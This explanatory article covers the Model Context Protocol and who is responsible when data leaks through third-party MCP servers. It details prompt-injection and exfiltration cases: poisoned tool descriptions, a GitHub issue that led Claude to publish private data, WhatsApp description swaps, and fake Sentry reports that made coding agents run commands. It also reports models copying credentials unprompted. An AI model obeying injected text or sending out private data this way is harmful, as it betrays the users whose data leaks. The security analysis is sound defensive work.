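# Who is responsible when data leaks through third-party MCP servers

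## What MCP servers are and who controls each part

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications such as ChatGPT and Claude use to call outside tools and data sources. Someone who connects ChatGPT to a work calendar, or Claude to a company's code, typically does so through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to the application and answers its calls. Documents and messages come into the conversation through the server, and parts of the conversation go out to it as inputs to each call. When private data reaches someone who should not have it, the customer who set up the connection, the company behind the AI application and whoever runs the server were all involved, and they disagree about who is responsible.

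Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released MCP on 25 November 2024 as a single protocol to replace the separate integrations developers had to write for every data source they wanted an assistant to reach (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). On 9 December 2025, it announced that it was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The project's maintainers kept their decision-making role. Some of them work for companies that sell MCP-connected products, so some of the firms whose responsibility is in dispute also help to write the rules.

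The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer and one of those maintainers, called it the largest revision since the launch. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless. The opening handshake and the session are gone, and each request carries its own protocol version and capabilities, according to *Key Changes* by Model Context Protocol, the project that maintains the standard and publishes under its name. The project's roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the date of the next revision.

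On the day of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build both ends of a connection. By November, Anthropic put the figure above 700 million, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). Automated build systems download the same libraries repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of programming activity than of the number of users. Tool calls are more relevant to leaks because every call sends data out. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reported that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but gave no base figure.

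### The model, the client and the server

The language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or read a file on its own. It works from its context, which consists of the vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has added, descriptions of the available tools, and results of earlier tool calls.

The client is the AI application, such as ChatGPT, Claude Desktop or a code editor. It assembles the context, passes it to the model, and carries messages between the model and the servers. (The specification calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for the components inside it that connect to servers, one per server. Here "client" covers both.) The vendor is the company that supplies the client and often develops the model too.

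The server developer, meaning whoever writes or operates the server, controls the server side. For each tool, the server gives the model a tool description, which is text explaining what the tool does and which inputs it takes. The server can also attach labels to a tool, such as one marking it as read-only.

MCP is designed to put most of the work on the client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a principle that servers should be extremely easy to build, so the client application handles the complicated parts. The client controls which connections exist, enforces security policies and consent requirements, and combines the material from all the servers into one context. However, the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, as the previous revision acknowledges (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a carelessly built client can still connect to servers.

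### One tool call, from request to answer

The specification's example is a weather tool. Suppose a user spends ten minutes preparing for a job interview with an AI application, pastes in a CV, and then asks about the weather in New York.

Before the user's question arrives, the client requests a list of the weather server's tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a tool named `get_weather`, a one-line description, and a single required input, a city name or zip code. The server developer learns only that a client has connected, usually which product it is, and which account is behind it if the server requires a sign-in. But the developer writes the tool's description and can change it later. The client [combines the tools from every connected server into a single list](), and the model chooses from it.

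According to the Model Context Protocol architecture guide, that list combines the tools from all servers, so the model receives the weather tool alongside whatever else the user has connected.

The user now sends the question, and the client passes the whole context to the model: the CV, the interview preparation, the question and the tool descriptions. The weather server has received none of this. Up to this point the user has controlled what went into the conversation and, unless an employer chose them, which servers were switched on.

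The model responds with a short structured request to call `get_weather` with the location "New York". This is still only text, sent to the client. The model has chosen the tool and written the input. The input matters more for privacy because a text field can hold any text. Here the model writes only the city's name, but it could write more. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* warns that even an honest server has access to whatever ChatGPT supplies, which may include sensitive data from earlier in the conversation.

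The client can then send the request, block it, or show it to the user and wait for an answer. The weather server still has none of the user's data, and this is the last point at which the vendor's software can withhold it.

If the client sends the tool call, the server receives the tool's name, the words "New York", some technical details about the client and, where there is a sign-in, a credential. It does not receive the CV or the rest of the conversation. Under the specification's design principles, the full history stays with the client, and no server should be able to see into another. But the server's developer can log "New York", keep it for years or pass it to another company, and neither the user nor the vendor has any technical means of getting it back.

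The server returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy." The client receives it and can check it before adding it to the context, where the model reads it along with everything else. The server developer controls the entire result. A server may also respond by requesting more information. In the specification's example, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username, which a weather service has no obvious need for, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

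Finally the model writes a reply, and the client displays it. The user sees that New York is partly cloudy, and might also see what the client sent to the server, depending on how the vendor designed the screen.

A real request often involves several servers. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. The four servers have no direct access to one another, but the model's context now holds material from all of them, and any of it can become an input to the next call. Within MCP, data therefore passes from one server to another through the model and the client, so *Architecture* gives the client control over interactions between servers.

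### Where a server runs and what its tools do

A local server runs on the user's computer, where the client typically starts it. A common example gives Claude Desktop access to files on the disk. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the internet. The error-tracking company Sentry, for example, hosts a remote server for its customers.

With a remote server, every call sends its inputs to another organisation. A server developer can also mark an input for the client to copy into the request's headers, where load balancers and similar intermediaries can read it. The specification advises developers against marking passwords or personal data this way.

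A call to a local server can stay on the user's computer, so Anthropic recommends local servers for sensitive enterprise data in its instructions for adding connectors to Claude. According to the same instructions, a local extension runs with the user's permissions and transmits no data unless it is designed to. That is reassuring only as far as the user trusts the designer, since a program with those permissions can open the user's files. The result of a local call also goes to the model, which usually runs in a data centre.

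A read action only fetches information, while a write action changes or sends something, such as deleting a file, posting a message or filing a support ticket. Clients commonly use this distinction to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. However, the server supplies the label, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool without labels is assumed by default to be able to change or destroy things.

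Even an accurate label can mislead users about privacy. A search is correctly labeled a "read" action because it only retrieves data, but it still sends the user's search terms to the server.

### The vendor's own servers, listed servers and custom servers

Some servers come from the company that makes the model. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. It had therefore built the model, the client and the server, though other companies still ran the services those servers connected to.

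Other servers appear in a directory that the vendor maintains. Claude's directory grew from just over 75 connectors in December 2025 to more than 950 by July 2026, and millions of people use them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Anthropic verifies some of the listed servers and labels others as community connectors.

A custom server is one that a user or administrator adds by its address, without review by the vendor. Anthropic calls these services unverified, and OpenAI describes them as third-party services under their own terms. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers when Claude's directory had about 75 connectors, so nearly all public servers were outside the directory.

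The label "custom" describes how a server was added to the client and doesn't reliably indicate who wrote it. Custom servers include a company's internal server, GitHub's official server when a customer types in its address (as Anthropic's instructions explain how to do), and servers from strangers, including unofficial ones that pass requests to a well-known service. OpenAI advises customers to connect to the payment company Stripe through the server Stripe itself hosts, since an unofficial one would add another organisation to those that receive the data.

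Control can also be split within the customer's organisation. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator adds the custom server for the whole organisation, and each member then signs in with their own account. An employee whose data passes through the server may have had no say in choosing it.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Every party in the weather example behaved well, but much of the dispute over responsibility concerns outsiders who interfere through the content the model reads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or tool result to make the model act against the user's wishes. This works because the user's request and the attacker's text arrive in the same context, and models cannot reliably tell them apart. Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

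OpenAI's documentation gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the model reads a comment that an attacker planted. The comment contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's website.

Prompt injection and data leaks can each occur without the other. An injected instruction might delete files without sending any data out, and a server that asks for more information than it needs can collect private data without any injection.

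Vendors say that a server the customer adds is a third-party service, which the vendor neither wrote nor verified and which operates under its own terms. They argue that the customer carries the risk because the customer chose to connect it. Critics reply that the vendor's application controls what the model sees, which data goes to which server and what the user has to approve. They therefore hold the vendor partly responsible for a leak, even when someone else wrote the server.

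## Three ways data leaves through a connected server

How much a vendor could have done about a leak depends on how it happened. Most reported cases need three things at once. A hostile instruction must reach the model (the entry), the model must have access to private data (the source), and there must be a way to send that data to the attacker (the exit). The programmer Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

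In the simplest pattern, the server's own developer is the attacker, and the instruction comes in and the data goes out through that same server. In the second, a legitimate server brings in text that a stranger wrote. In the third, the instruction comes in through one server and the private data goes out through another, which makes the leak very hard for any single server developer to notice.

### The server's own developer takes the data

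This kind of leak can happen without a trick, because the server developer decides which inputs a tool requests. Besides the city, a weather tool could have a field for "travel plans" or "relevant background", which the model would fill in from the conversation.

A hostile developer can go further and put instructions to the model in the tool description. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, an April 2025 post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a server that poses as a spelling and compliance checker. Its description contains an instruction to copy the entire conversation so far into the tool's input whenever a certain everyday phrase comes up. The instruction is in place before the user asks for anything, and ordinary chat can trigger it.

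The client sends the conversation as an ordinary tool input, so the principle that the full history stays with the client doesn't prevent this leak. The tool description also includes an instruction to send earlier tool results, so the client also sends any emails or source code that a legitimate server fetched.

Trail of Bits points out that the trigger could also be a pattern, such as a string of digits in the format of a bank account number. The server would then do nothing suspicious until such data appeared, and it could keep collecting for months if the user left it installed. Trail of Bits doesn't identify a client or model or give a success rate, so its post shows that the method is possible but provides little evidence of how often it works. Most of its advice was for users, such as vetting the source and removing unused servers, but it also recommended alerts whenever a tool description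 changes.

*We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (Fang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often attacks succeed when hostile instructions are placed in tool descriptions and tool results. The team tested eight models on 20 tasks. The crudest method, an undisguised instruction, succeeded in 10% of trials with Doubao-1.5-Pro and in 67% with Qwen3-14B. These models are now old. The team also scored success with content-moderation software, so the percentages measure harmful output, not rates of data theft. Screening servers with a second model might not be enough to protect a client, because the models the team used as screeners caught every undisguised instruction but missed some of the disguised ones.

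### A legitimate server delivers an outsider's instruction

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, runs an official MCP server that lets an assistant read and change a user's repositories. Some repositories are private. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and it appears on the project's page.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated how private data can leak through a connected GitHub server. The researchers, whose firm sells security tools for AI agents, set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. They filed an issue containing hostile instructions in the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull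 request (a proposed change to the code) on the public project, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The attack came in through the same server that supplied the data and sent it out, and that server worked as GitHub had built it. The owner had authorised every type of call used. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls. Its post describes one successful run on demonstration data, with a model that is now several generations old, and gives no success rate.

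Invariant Labs concluded that there was no flaw in the server's code, that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with server-side patches, and that the remedy had to come at the level of the whole agent system. That seems right about the cause. But it undersells what a server developer can do, as GitHub's later changes show:

- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) made its server inspect tool calls involving public repositories and block credentials, such as access tokens, by default. A salary is not a credential, so this check would have let the demonstration's data through.
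- In December, GitHub (2025) began stripping out invisible characters and other hidden text by default. The issue in the demonstration, part of which Willison quotes, was plain readable English.
- The December release also added a "lockdown mode". According to GitHub's documentation, it shows the assistant only content from people with permission to change the repository. This would have kept the hostile issue away from the model.

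However, the customer has to turn lockdown mode on, and it has an obvious drawback for a public project, which exists partly to get input from strangers. It has also had a bug, described in a 2026 entry in the vulnerability database of Docker, a software company. The server could store one user's permissions and apply them to another, so an outsider's text might still reach the model.

Invariant Labs had already tried a version of the same attack on WhatsApp. In an experiment added to *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) two days after publication, the attacker needed only the target's phone number. The attacker sent a message, which the target's assistant (in the code editor Cursor) read while listing recent chats. The assistant then leaked the target's contacts. Invariant Labs found this slightly harder than attacking through a tool description. The message had to look like part of the data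 format around it, and the researchers suspected that models give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions.

#### The Sentry case

A year later, the most prominent example involved Sentry, an error-tracking service. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that any visitor's browser can send an error report. Sentry says the key is safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them.

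Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used such keys to submit fake errors, with text formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a fault. When a developer asked a coding assistant to fix the outstanding errors, the assistant fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the text as guidance and ran the command it contained. The command downloaded Tenet's test package and ran it with the developer's permissions. A malicious package could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and sent them to an attacker.

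Sentry's MCP server was only the entry point in this case. It performed only a read action, so a read-only label would have been accurate. The private data was on the developer's computer, and the exit was the command line, which the coding assistant could already use.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys could be used to send Sentry a fake error report, and counted more than 100 agents that acted on one. The 2,388 organisations were exposed, but an attack could succeed only if someone there had also connected an assistant to Sentry, let it run commands, and asked it about the errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the test package ran at more than 100 organisations, on Windows, macOS and automated cloud systems.

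The 85% success rate in the press coverage is harder to verify. The summary at the top of Tenet's post omits it, though it includes the other two figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests. A blog post by the company Propelex applies it to more than 100 consenting organisations and adds that the only failures were agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. None of the three gives the number of attempts or a breakdown by client or model. Tenet also sells protection against this kind of attack. The figure is good evidence that the method often worked on widely used products in mid-2026, but it is not reliable as a precise rate.

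Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to attempt a fix for the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. According to Propelex, Sentry left the rest to the companies that make the models. Sentry has a point, since its product depends on accepting reports from any browser. But its MCP server returned a stranger's text in a form that looked just like Sentry's own advice, and Sentry could at least have marked which words came from outside. It is uncertain how much that would have helped, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents ran the command even after an instruction to ignore untrusted data.

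In August, Tenet presented a variant in which the attacker's instruction enters through a security log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that a firewall blocks the attacker's request but records it word for word, and an agent later reads the record and follows the instruction in it. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that, according to Tenet, half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure is also an estimate of exposure.

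People who study server security often treat these attacks as outside their field. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers reachable over the internet, excludes them because the threat "targets the AI client rather than the server".

### The attack crosses from one server to another

The main experiment in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, from April 2025, used a legitimate WhatsApp server and an attacker-controlled server that offered a random fact of the day. When the user first installed the fact server, its tool description was harmless. On its second launch, the server supplied a new description with instructions for the model to replace the recipient's number and include the chat history when using the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages.

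The next time the user sent a WhatsApp message from Cursor, the history went to the attacker's number. It was sent as a WhatsApp message from the user's own account, so WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection. Cursor never called the fact server. Running that server in a sealed environment would not have helped, because all it supplied was text. Invariant Labs noted that clients at the time did not tell users when a description changed, and that Cursor's approval prompt hid most of the outgoing message past the right edge of its box. The post does not say which model Cursor was running or how many attempts the researchers made.

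In *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025), the data leaves through the hostile server instead. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from Anthropic's documentation. The new code contained a prompt template offering "personalised" weather advice and a tool that posts data to a free public web address. They used a copy of Claude Desktop (version 0.12.9) that was also connected, through a bank server, to one author's real Monzo account. The whole setup took less than two hours. When that author requested a forecast through the template, the model found the bank server's balance tool, called it, and passed the balance, the author's location and the time to the weather server.

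Claude Desktop asked for approval at every step, but the attacker was the one approving, so the experiment doesn't measure how many ordinary users would have said yes. Croce and South concede that a careful user might wonder why a weather service has to send data anywhere. The bank server behaved correctly throughout the demonstration, answering a properly authorised request for a balance.

Neither of these attacks relied on a bug in the legitimate server, so its developer had nothing to patch. Croce and South called for protocol changes that would let users mark a server as sensitive and restrict how it combines with others. The July 2026 specification still leaves interactions between servers to the client.

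Data can also cross between servers when nobody is attacking. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 147 ordinary office and programming tasks using eight trustworthy servers. They planted fake credentials in the files, databases and web pages, then searched the models' tool calls for the exact strings. Some tasks asked only for a summary, a report or a script, so the models could have left the credentials out. In these tasks, the models still copied the credentials across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero to 74.4% depending on the data's route, and most of the copied data came from a web browser.

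These percentages overstate the rate of actual leaks, because Li and colleagues also count data moving between two places on the same machine as crossing a boundary. A password in the wrong folder has not reached a stranger, but it may be in a report that the user is about to send out. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not catch this, because there are none.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

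Researchers staged all of the attacks described so far, most of them with their own accounts or test data. Tenet's package ran on other organisations' machines, but Tenet controlled it, and there are no reports of an attacker using the method to steal anything. Researchers do not always distinguish staged attacks from real ones. Li and colleagues, for example, list the GitHub case among "real-world incidents", although Invariant Labs ran it on demonstration repositories.

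The same list includes a fault in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations to other customers. The server failed to keep its customers' data separate, which is the server developer's job on any account of responsibility. The leak required no hostile instruction and no mistake by a model. At least one malicious server is also known to have been in real use. The postmark-mcp package secretly copied its users' outgoing email to an outsider.

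Attempts at prompt injection are becoming more common. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of instructions hidden in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Those figures cover AI systems in general and count detected attempts, not successful thefts. On the public record, the attacks work, attackers are trying similar ones, and documented losses through MCP servers are still few. The number of unnoticed losses is unknown, since several of these methods leave the user looking at a normal reply.

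### Counting the combinations

The table sets out the demonstrated attacks by where each part of the leak took place.

| Case | Entry | Source | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Hostile server | The conversation | Hostile server |
| GitHub issue | GitHub server | GitHub server | GitHub server |
| WhatsApp message | WhatsApp server | WhatsApp server | WhatsApp server |
| Sentry error report | Sentry server | Developer's computer | Command line |
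| WhatsApp and fact of the day | Fact server | WhatsApp server | WhatsApp server |
| Weather and bank | Weather server | Bank server | Weather server |

If a user connects ten servers, any of them might be the entry, the source or the exit, so there are at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Ten of these stay within a single server. The other 990 involve two or three servers, and someone who inspects the servers one at a time will not see them. An eleventh server raises the maximum to 1,331.

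The figure of 1,000 is an upper bound because most servers can't fill all three roles. A calculator holds no private data, and a tool that only reads a calendar may have no way to send text to a stranger. If three of the ten servers bring in outside text, four hold private data and two can send text out, the number of combinations falls to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how common each ability is. Of 1,360 public servers, 128 were confirmed to be able to bring in outside text, 155 to reach private data and 96 to send data out. Only two could do all three. Ten servers picked at random would include, on average, about one that could bring in outside text, one that could reach private data and fewer than one that could send data out. But real users choose servers for email, files and web browsing, a combination close to ideal for an attacker.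 The count of 128 also includes only servers with tools that fetch outside content. Any server with a hostile developer can bring in outside text, because every tool has a description.

An attack can fail even when the tools have the abilities it needs. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of popular tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers attribute its failure to the model having no natural reason to use those tools together.

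The choice of model mattered even more. Zhao and colleagues ran one chain (fetch a web page, read a file, send an email) with three wordings in five clients, again without approval prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while the attack succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek-R1. The test used only three fixed wordings, so it can't show that newer models have solved the problem. The following year, Tenet succeeded against leading coding agents with text tailored to look like Sentry's advice.

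Zhao and colleagues conclude that a given model behaves much the same in every client, but their results contain an exception. GPT-4.1 leaked the file in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex and in 3 of 60 across the other four clients. With so few runs, this might be partly luck, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how a client presents outside text and tools to the model can affect whether it leaks data.

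The ceiling of 1,000 covers only the servers. The client adds more sources of data and more ways for data to leave, such as the conversation in the Trail of Bits case and the command line in the Sentry case. More importantly, the client is the only component that every combination passes through. In Croce and South's experiment, the bank's developer could see a balance request and the weather server's developer could see an incoming message. Only the client handled both, along with the text that had prompted them. Whether it could have recognised the sequence as theft is a separate question.

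There are exceptions when servers run on the same computer and one of them is unsecured. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server whose local component accepted commands without authentication. Any other program running under the same user, including another MCP server, could send messages from the user's account and attach private files to them. That traffic would have bypassed the AI application, so no control there could have stopped it. The server's developer fixed the flaw in version 0.2.1, in July 2026.

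## What vendors disclaim, and their reasons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all tell customers that a custom server is someone else's service. They also make statements about who has checked the server, what happens to data sent to it, and who bears any loss. Some of these statements are easier to defend than others.

### The wording of the disclaimers

OpenAI tells customers that custom servers are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and are third-party services with their own terms. Before ChatGPT creates the connection, the customer must review a risk warning and select "I understand and want to continue". On 15 December 2025, OpenAI added the same disclaimer to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), a guide for business customers that calls custom servers "MCP custom apps".

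Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, customers use apps at their own risk and are solely responsible for the actions they take with them. "Apps" means any connection between ChatGPT and an outside service, including custom servers. By enabling an app, the customer agrees to "authorize and instruct us to send your App Data" to the service behind it. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for the data after it arrives, unless OpenAI owns that service.

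The instruction clause is important because the vendor's own software sends the data, and the clause treats this as the customer's instruction. That is reasonable when a user asks about the weather in New York, but it fits poorly when an attacker's text leads the model to send out a password reset code, since the customer's only "instruction" was to enable the app at some earlier date. The clause covers "applicable portions" of the customer's content, but OpenAI does not define those portions.

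The same terms make users of Dots (OpenAI's personal agents) and related features responsible for the content the agents share on their behalf and for suitable oversight. The terms also exclude any warranty that content will be secure in beta features. OpenAI describes developer mode, the setting administrators use to add custom servers, as a beta feature.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) require server developers to take reasonable security measures, protect the requests they receive, and report breaches promptly. OpenAI promises reasonable security measures for its own services, and it may review apps but has no duty to. Both sides agree that neither handles personal data on the other's behalf.

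These developer terms also cover custom connectors that customers create in developer mode. Under the Service terms, the customer must ensure that a custom app and the service behind it comply with the developer terms. On a plain reading, a customer who enters the address of a stranger's server is responsible for that server's compliance and must cover OpenAI's losses if third parties bring claims over it. OpenAI probably wrote the terms for people who build their own servers, but a customer who connects to a stranger's server can't inspect its code any more than OpenAI can.

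Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* similarly describes custom servers as "arbitrary services" that the company has not verified. In its directory documentation, Anthropic says it does not run third-party servers or control how they handle data, whatever review label a server carries. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals use third-party integrations at their own risk and are responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf. The terms cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's last six months of payments, though Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits.

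Microsoft has the broadest disclaimer. In *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, a guide to its AI agent-building platform Foundry, Microsoft writes that third parties create the remote servers, that it does not test or verify them, and that it has "no responsibility to you or others" for their use. "Others" would include a patient or client who never chose a server but whose records leaked. The claim that third parties create the servers is too sweeping, because the guide's own examples connect to a server from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

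Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store* has no comparable disclaimer. Google relies on settings instead. An organisation's policy blocks custom servers until an administrator overrides the policy and allows the server's address, and every tool starts switched off. The customer still decides whether to connect a server, but must take several deliberate steps to do so.

### Data retention and residency

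Business customers often pay for guarantees about where a vendor keeps their data and for how long. OpenAI offers data residency, which keeps processing and storage in a chosen region, and zero data retention, under which it does not store the customer's content.

Neither guarantee extends to an MCP server. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of an organisation with data residency in Europe. OpenAI keeps processing and storage in Europe until data goes to the MCP server. The server's policies then apply, and the customer is responsible for making sure those policies meet its own requirements.

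The whitepaper describes a "trust boundary" around the systems OpenAI secures. Data that ChatGPT fetches through an app stays inside this boundary, but data it sends to a custom server leaves it, and OpenAI tells customers to treat this as sharing data externally. Suppose a company in Frankfurt has European data residency and connects a travel-booking server hosted in Texas. Each search could send an employee's name and travel dates to the United States without breaching OpenAI's residency guarantee.

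OpenAI's rules for health data are harder to reconcile. According to the whitepaper, customers can use apps with data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, if they have a suitable agreement with the app's provider. Yet the developer terms, which also apply to custom connectors, forbid apps from processing any protected health information.

The data residency clauses are the most convincing part of OpenAI's position because they set the limit of its responsibility where its technical control ends. But that limit also leaves OpenAI responsible for everything that happens before the data is sent, including what the model writes in the tool call.

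### Three claims in one disclaimer

Vendors state in their disclaimers that they have no control over what a server does with data after receiving it, that they have not checked the server, and that the customer bears the loss if a prompt injection causes a leak.

Vendors' lack of control over remote servers is a technical fact that they can do little to change. They could change the lack of checking, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do review some servers. Unlike these facts, the allocation of risk is a decision about who should answer for a loss, and it needs reasons.

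Vendors often state that a third-party service is not theirs and conclude, without further argument, that they are not responsible for it. In its terms for schools, for example, Anthropic states that third-party features are not part of its services and that, "accordingly", it is not responsible for them. This would be a good reason if the leak happened inside the third party's service, but it is a weaker one if Claude caused the leak by sending that service something it should not have.

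### The case for the vendors' position

Vendors have a good case for disclaiming responsibility, largely because they cannot see inside the servers. A client can read a server's tool descriptions and results, but not its code, its database or the list of people with access to them. Even a thorough check could be out of date the next day if the server's developer changes the code. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that tools may change unexpectedly. The fault that exposed Asana customers' projects to other customers was in a part of the system that no AI vendor could repair. OpenAI can cut off a server that causes problems, but this does not remove data the server already holds.

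Vendors can also point to the benefits of an open standard. Listing in Claude's directory is optional, and Anthropic lets anyone with a server's address add it as a custom connector. If vendors were responsible for every server, they would probably allow only those they had approved. Small developers would have to wait for permission, and a few AI companies would decide which services their customers could use.

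Companies with internal systems would lose even more. OpenAI offers a secure tunnel that lets ChatGPT reach a server inside a company's private network. The company runs its end of the tunnel and decides who may use the server. OpenAI has no obvious way to vet such a server, and many companies would not want it to try. When one of these servers mishandles data, it's hard to see why OpenAI should be responsible.

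The customer also chooses which server to connect and knows more about the data than the vendor does. In a business account, only owners and administrators can add a custom server to ChatGPT, and each user then has to link an account before using it. OpenAI warns programmers that a malicious server "can exfiltrate sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context".

OpenAI generally can't know which data a customer considers sensitive. A relocation service might have a good reason to request an employee's income and home address, while a flight-booking service probably does not. The customer is also more likely to know whether strangers can write to its support desk or edit its shared documents. This argument is strongest for companies with a security team, weaker for someone who adds a weather server at home, and weakest for an employee whose administrator chose the server.

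Vendors are asking for the treatment that software companies usually get. Programmers routinely install packages written by strangers, under licences that disclaim all warranties. If a package is malicious, few people blame the company behind the programming language. The postmark-mcp package fits this comparison well because it could copy its users' outgoing email without deceiving a model.

The comparison between MCP servers and software packages works less well for prompt injection through a server that isn't malicious. GitHub's server worked as coded, as a package normally does, but private data still leaked because the model followed a stranger's instructions. OpenAI recognises this difference in its guidance.

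### OpenAI's risk table

OpenAI gives customers a table of six risks to consider before they use a custom server. For each one, it answers whether trusting the server's developer is enough and suggests what the customer can do. In shortened form:

| Risk | Is it safe if the customer trusts the developer? | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions in content the server can reach | No | Avoid servers that could contain untrusted content; limit access |
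| A server requests more data than it needs | Not necessarily | Review the inputs each tool requests |
| An injection makes ChatGPT fetch data from the custom server and send it to an attacker | No | Consider whether the risk is worth taking; limit access |
| An injection leaks data through a write action on the custom server | No | Review write actions carefully |
| An injection leaks data through a read action on a malicious server | Largely | Use only developers you trust |
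| An injection causes a harmful write action | No | Review write actions carefully; limit access |

A trusted developer's server can still return content with planted instructions, such as OpenAI's example of a support request containing a prompt injection. Trusting the developer "does not make this safe", because the customer would also have to trust all the content the server can reach. The GitHub and Sentry attacks worked this way. A vendor's check of GitHub's server would not have removed the danger, and GitHub did not misuse any data. The vendor's lack of checking and control therefore doesn't explain the disclaimer in these cases, which only assigns the risk to the customer. OpenAI's advice to avoid every server that could contain untrusted content is also difficult to follow, because it would rule out most email and support systems, which exist to receive messages from outsiders.

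**Excessive requests.** In the second example, a flight-booking server requests the user's annual income, home address and a summary of the conversation. OpenAI points out that an honest developer might consider this reasonable when the customer does not. The vendor's position is strong here because it has not checked the server, it can't control what the developer does with the answers, and the customer is the best judge of what is acceptable. The customer can also review the requested inputs when installing the server, but this review shows only the field names, and the model decides later what to write in them.

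**Data fetched from the custom server.** In the third case, the injection arrives through a different server, such as email, and contains instructions for ChatGPT to read an internal tool and send the contents to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that everything in the custom server could be safe and trusted. Checking the server more closely would not help, and its developer does nothing wrong. OpenAI advises customers to limit access and to consider whether taking the risk "makes sense". Limiting access can reduce the damage, but OpenAI suggests no way for the customer to stop an attack in progress. The customer's choice to take the risk is therefore almost the only basis for assigning it to them.

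**Data leaked through a write action.** An injection can also make ChatGPT put private data somewhere the attacker can see it, such as a reply in a support system. The server delivers the message correctly. OpenAI's warning applies to any write action whose effects an attacker can see, which would include the pull request in the GitHub demonstration. The customer's main defence is to notice the private data when reviewing the action, which depends on how much the client shows.

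A data leak through a read action is the only case in which OpenAI considers trust in the developer largely sufficient. It considers the risk "likely minimal" if the developer labels the tools correctly and does not steal the inputs. The vendor's factual claims that it has not checked the developer and can't control what the developer does both matter here, because the leak depends on the developer being dishonest or careless.

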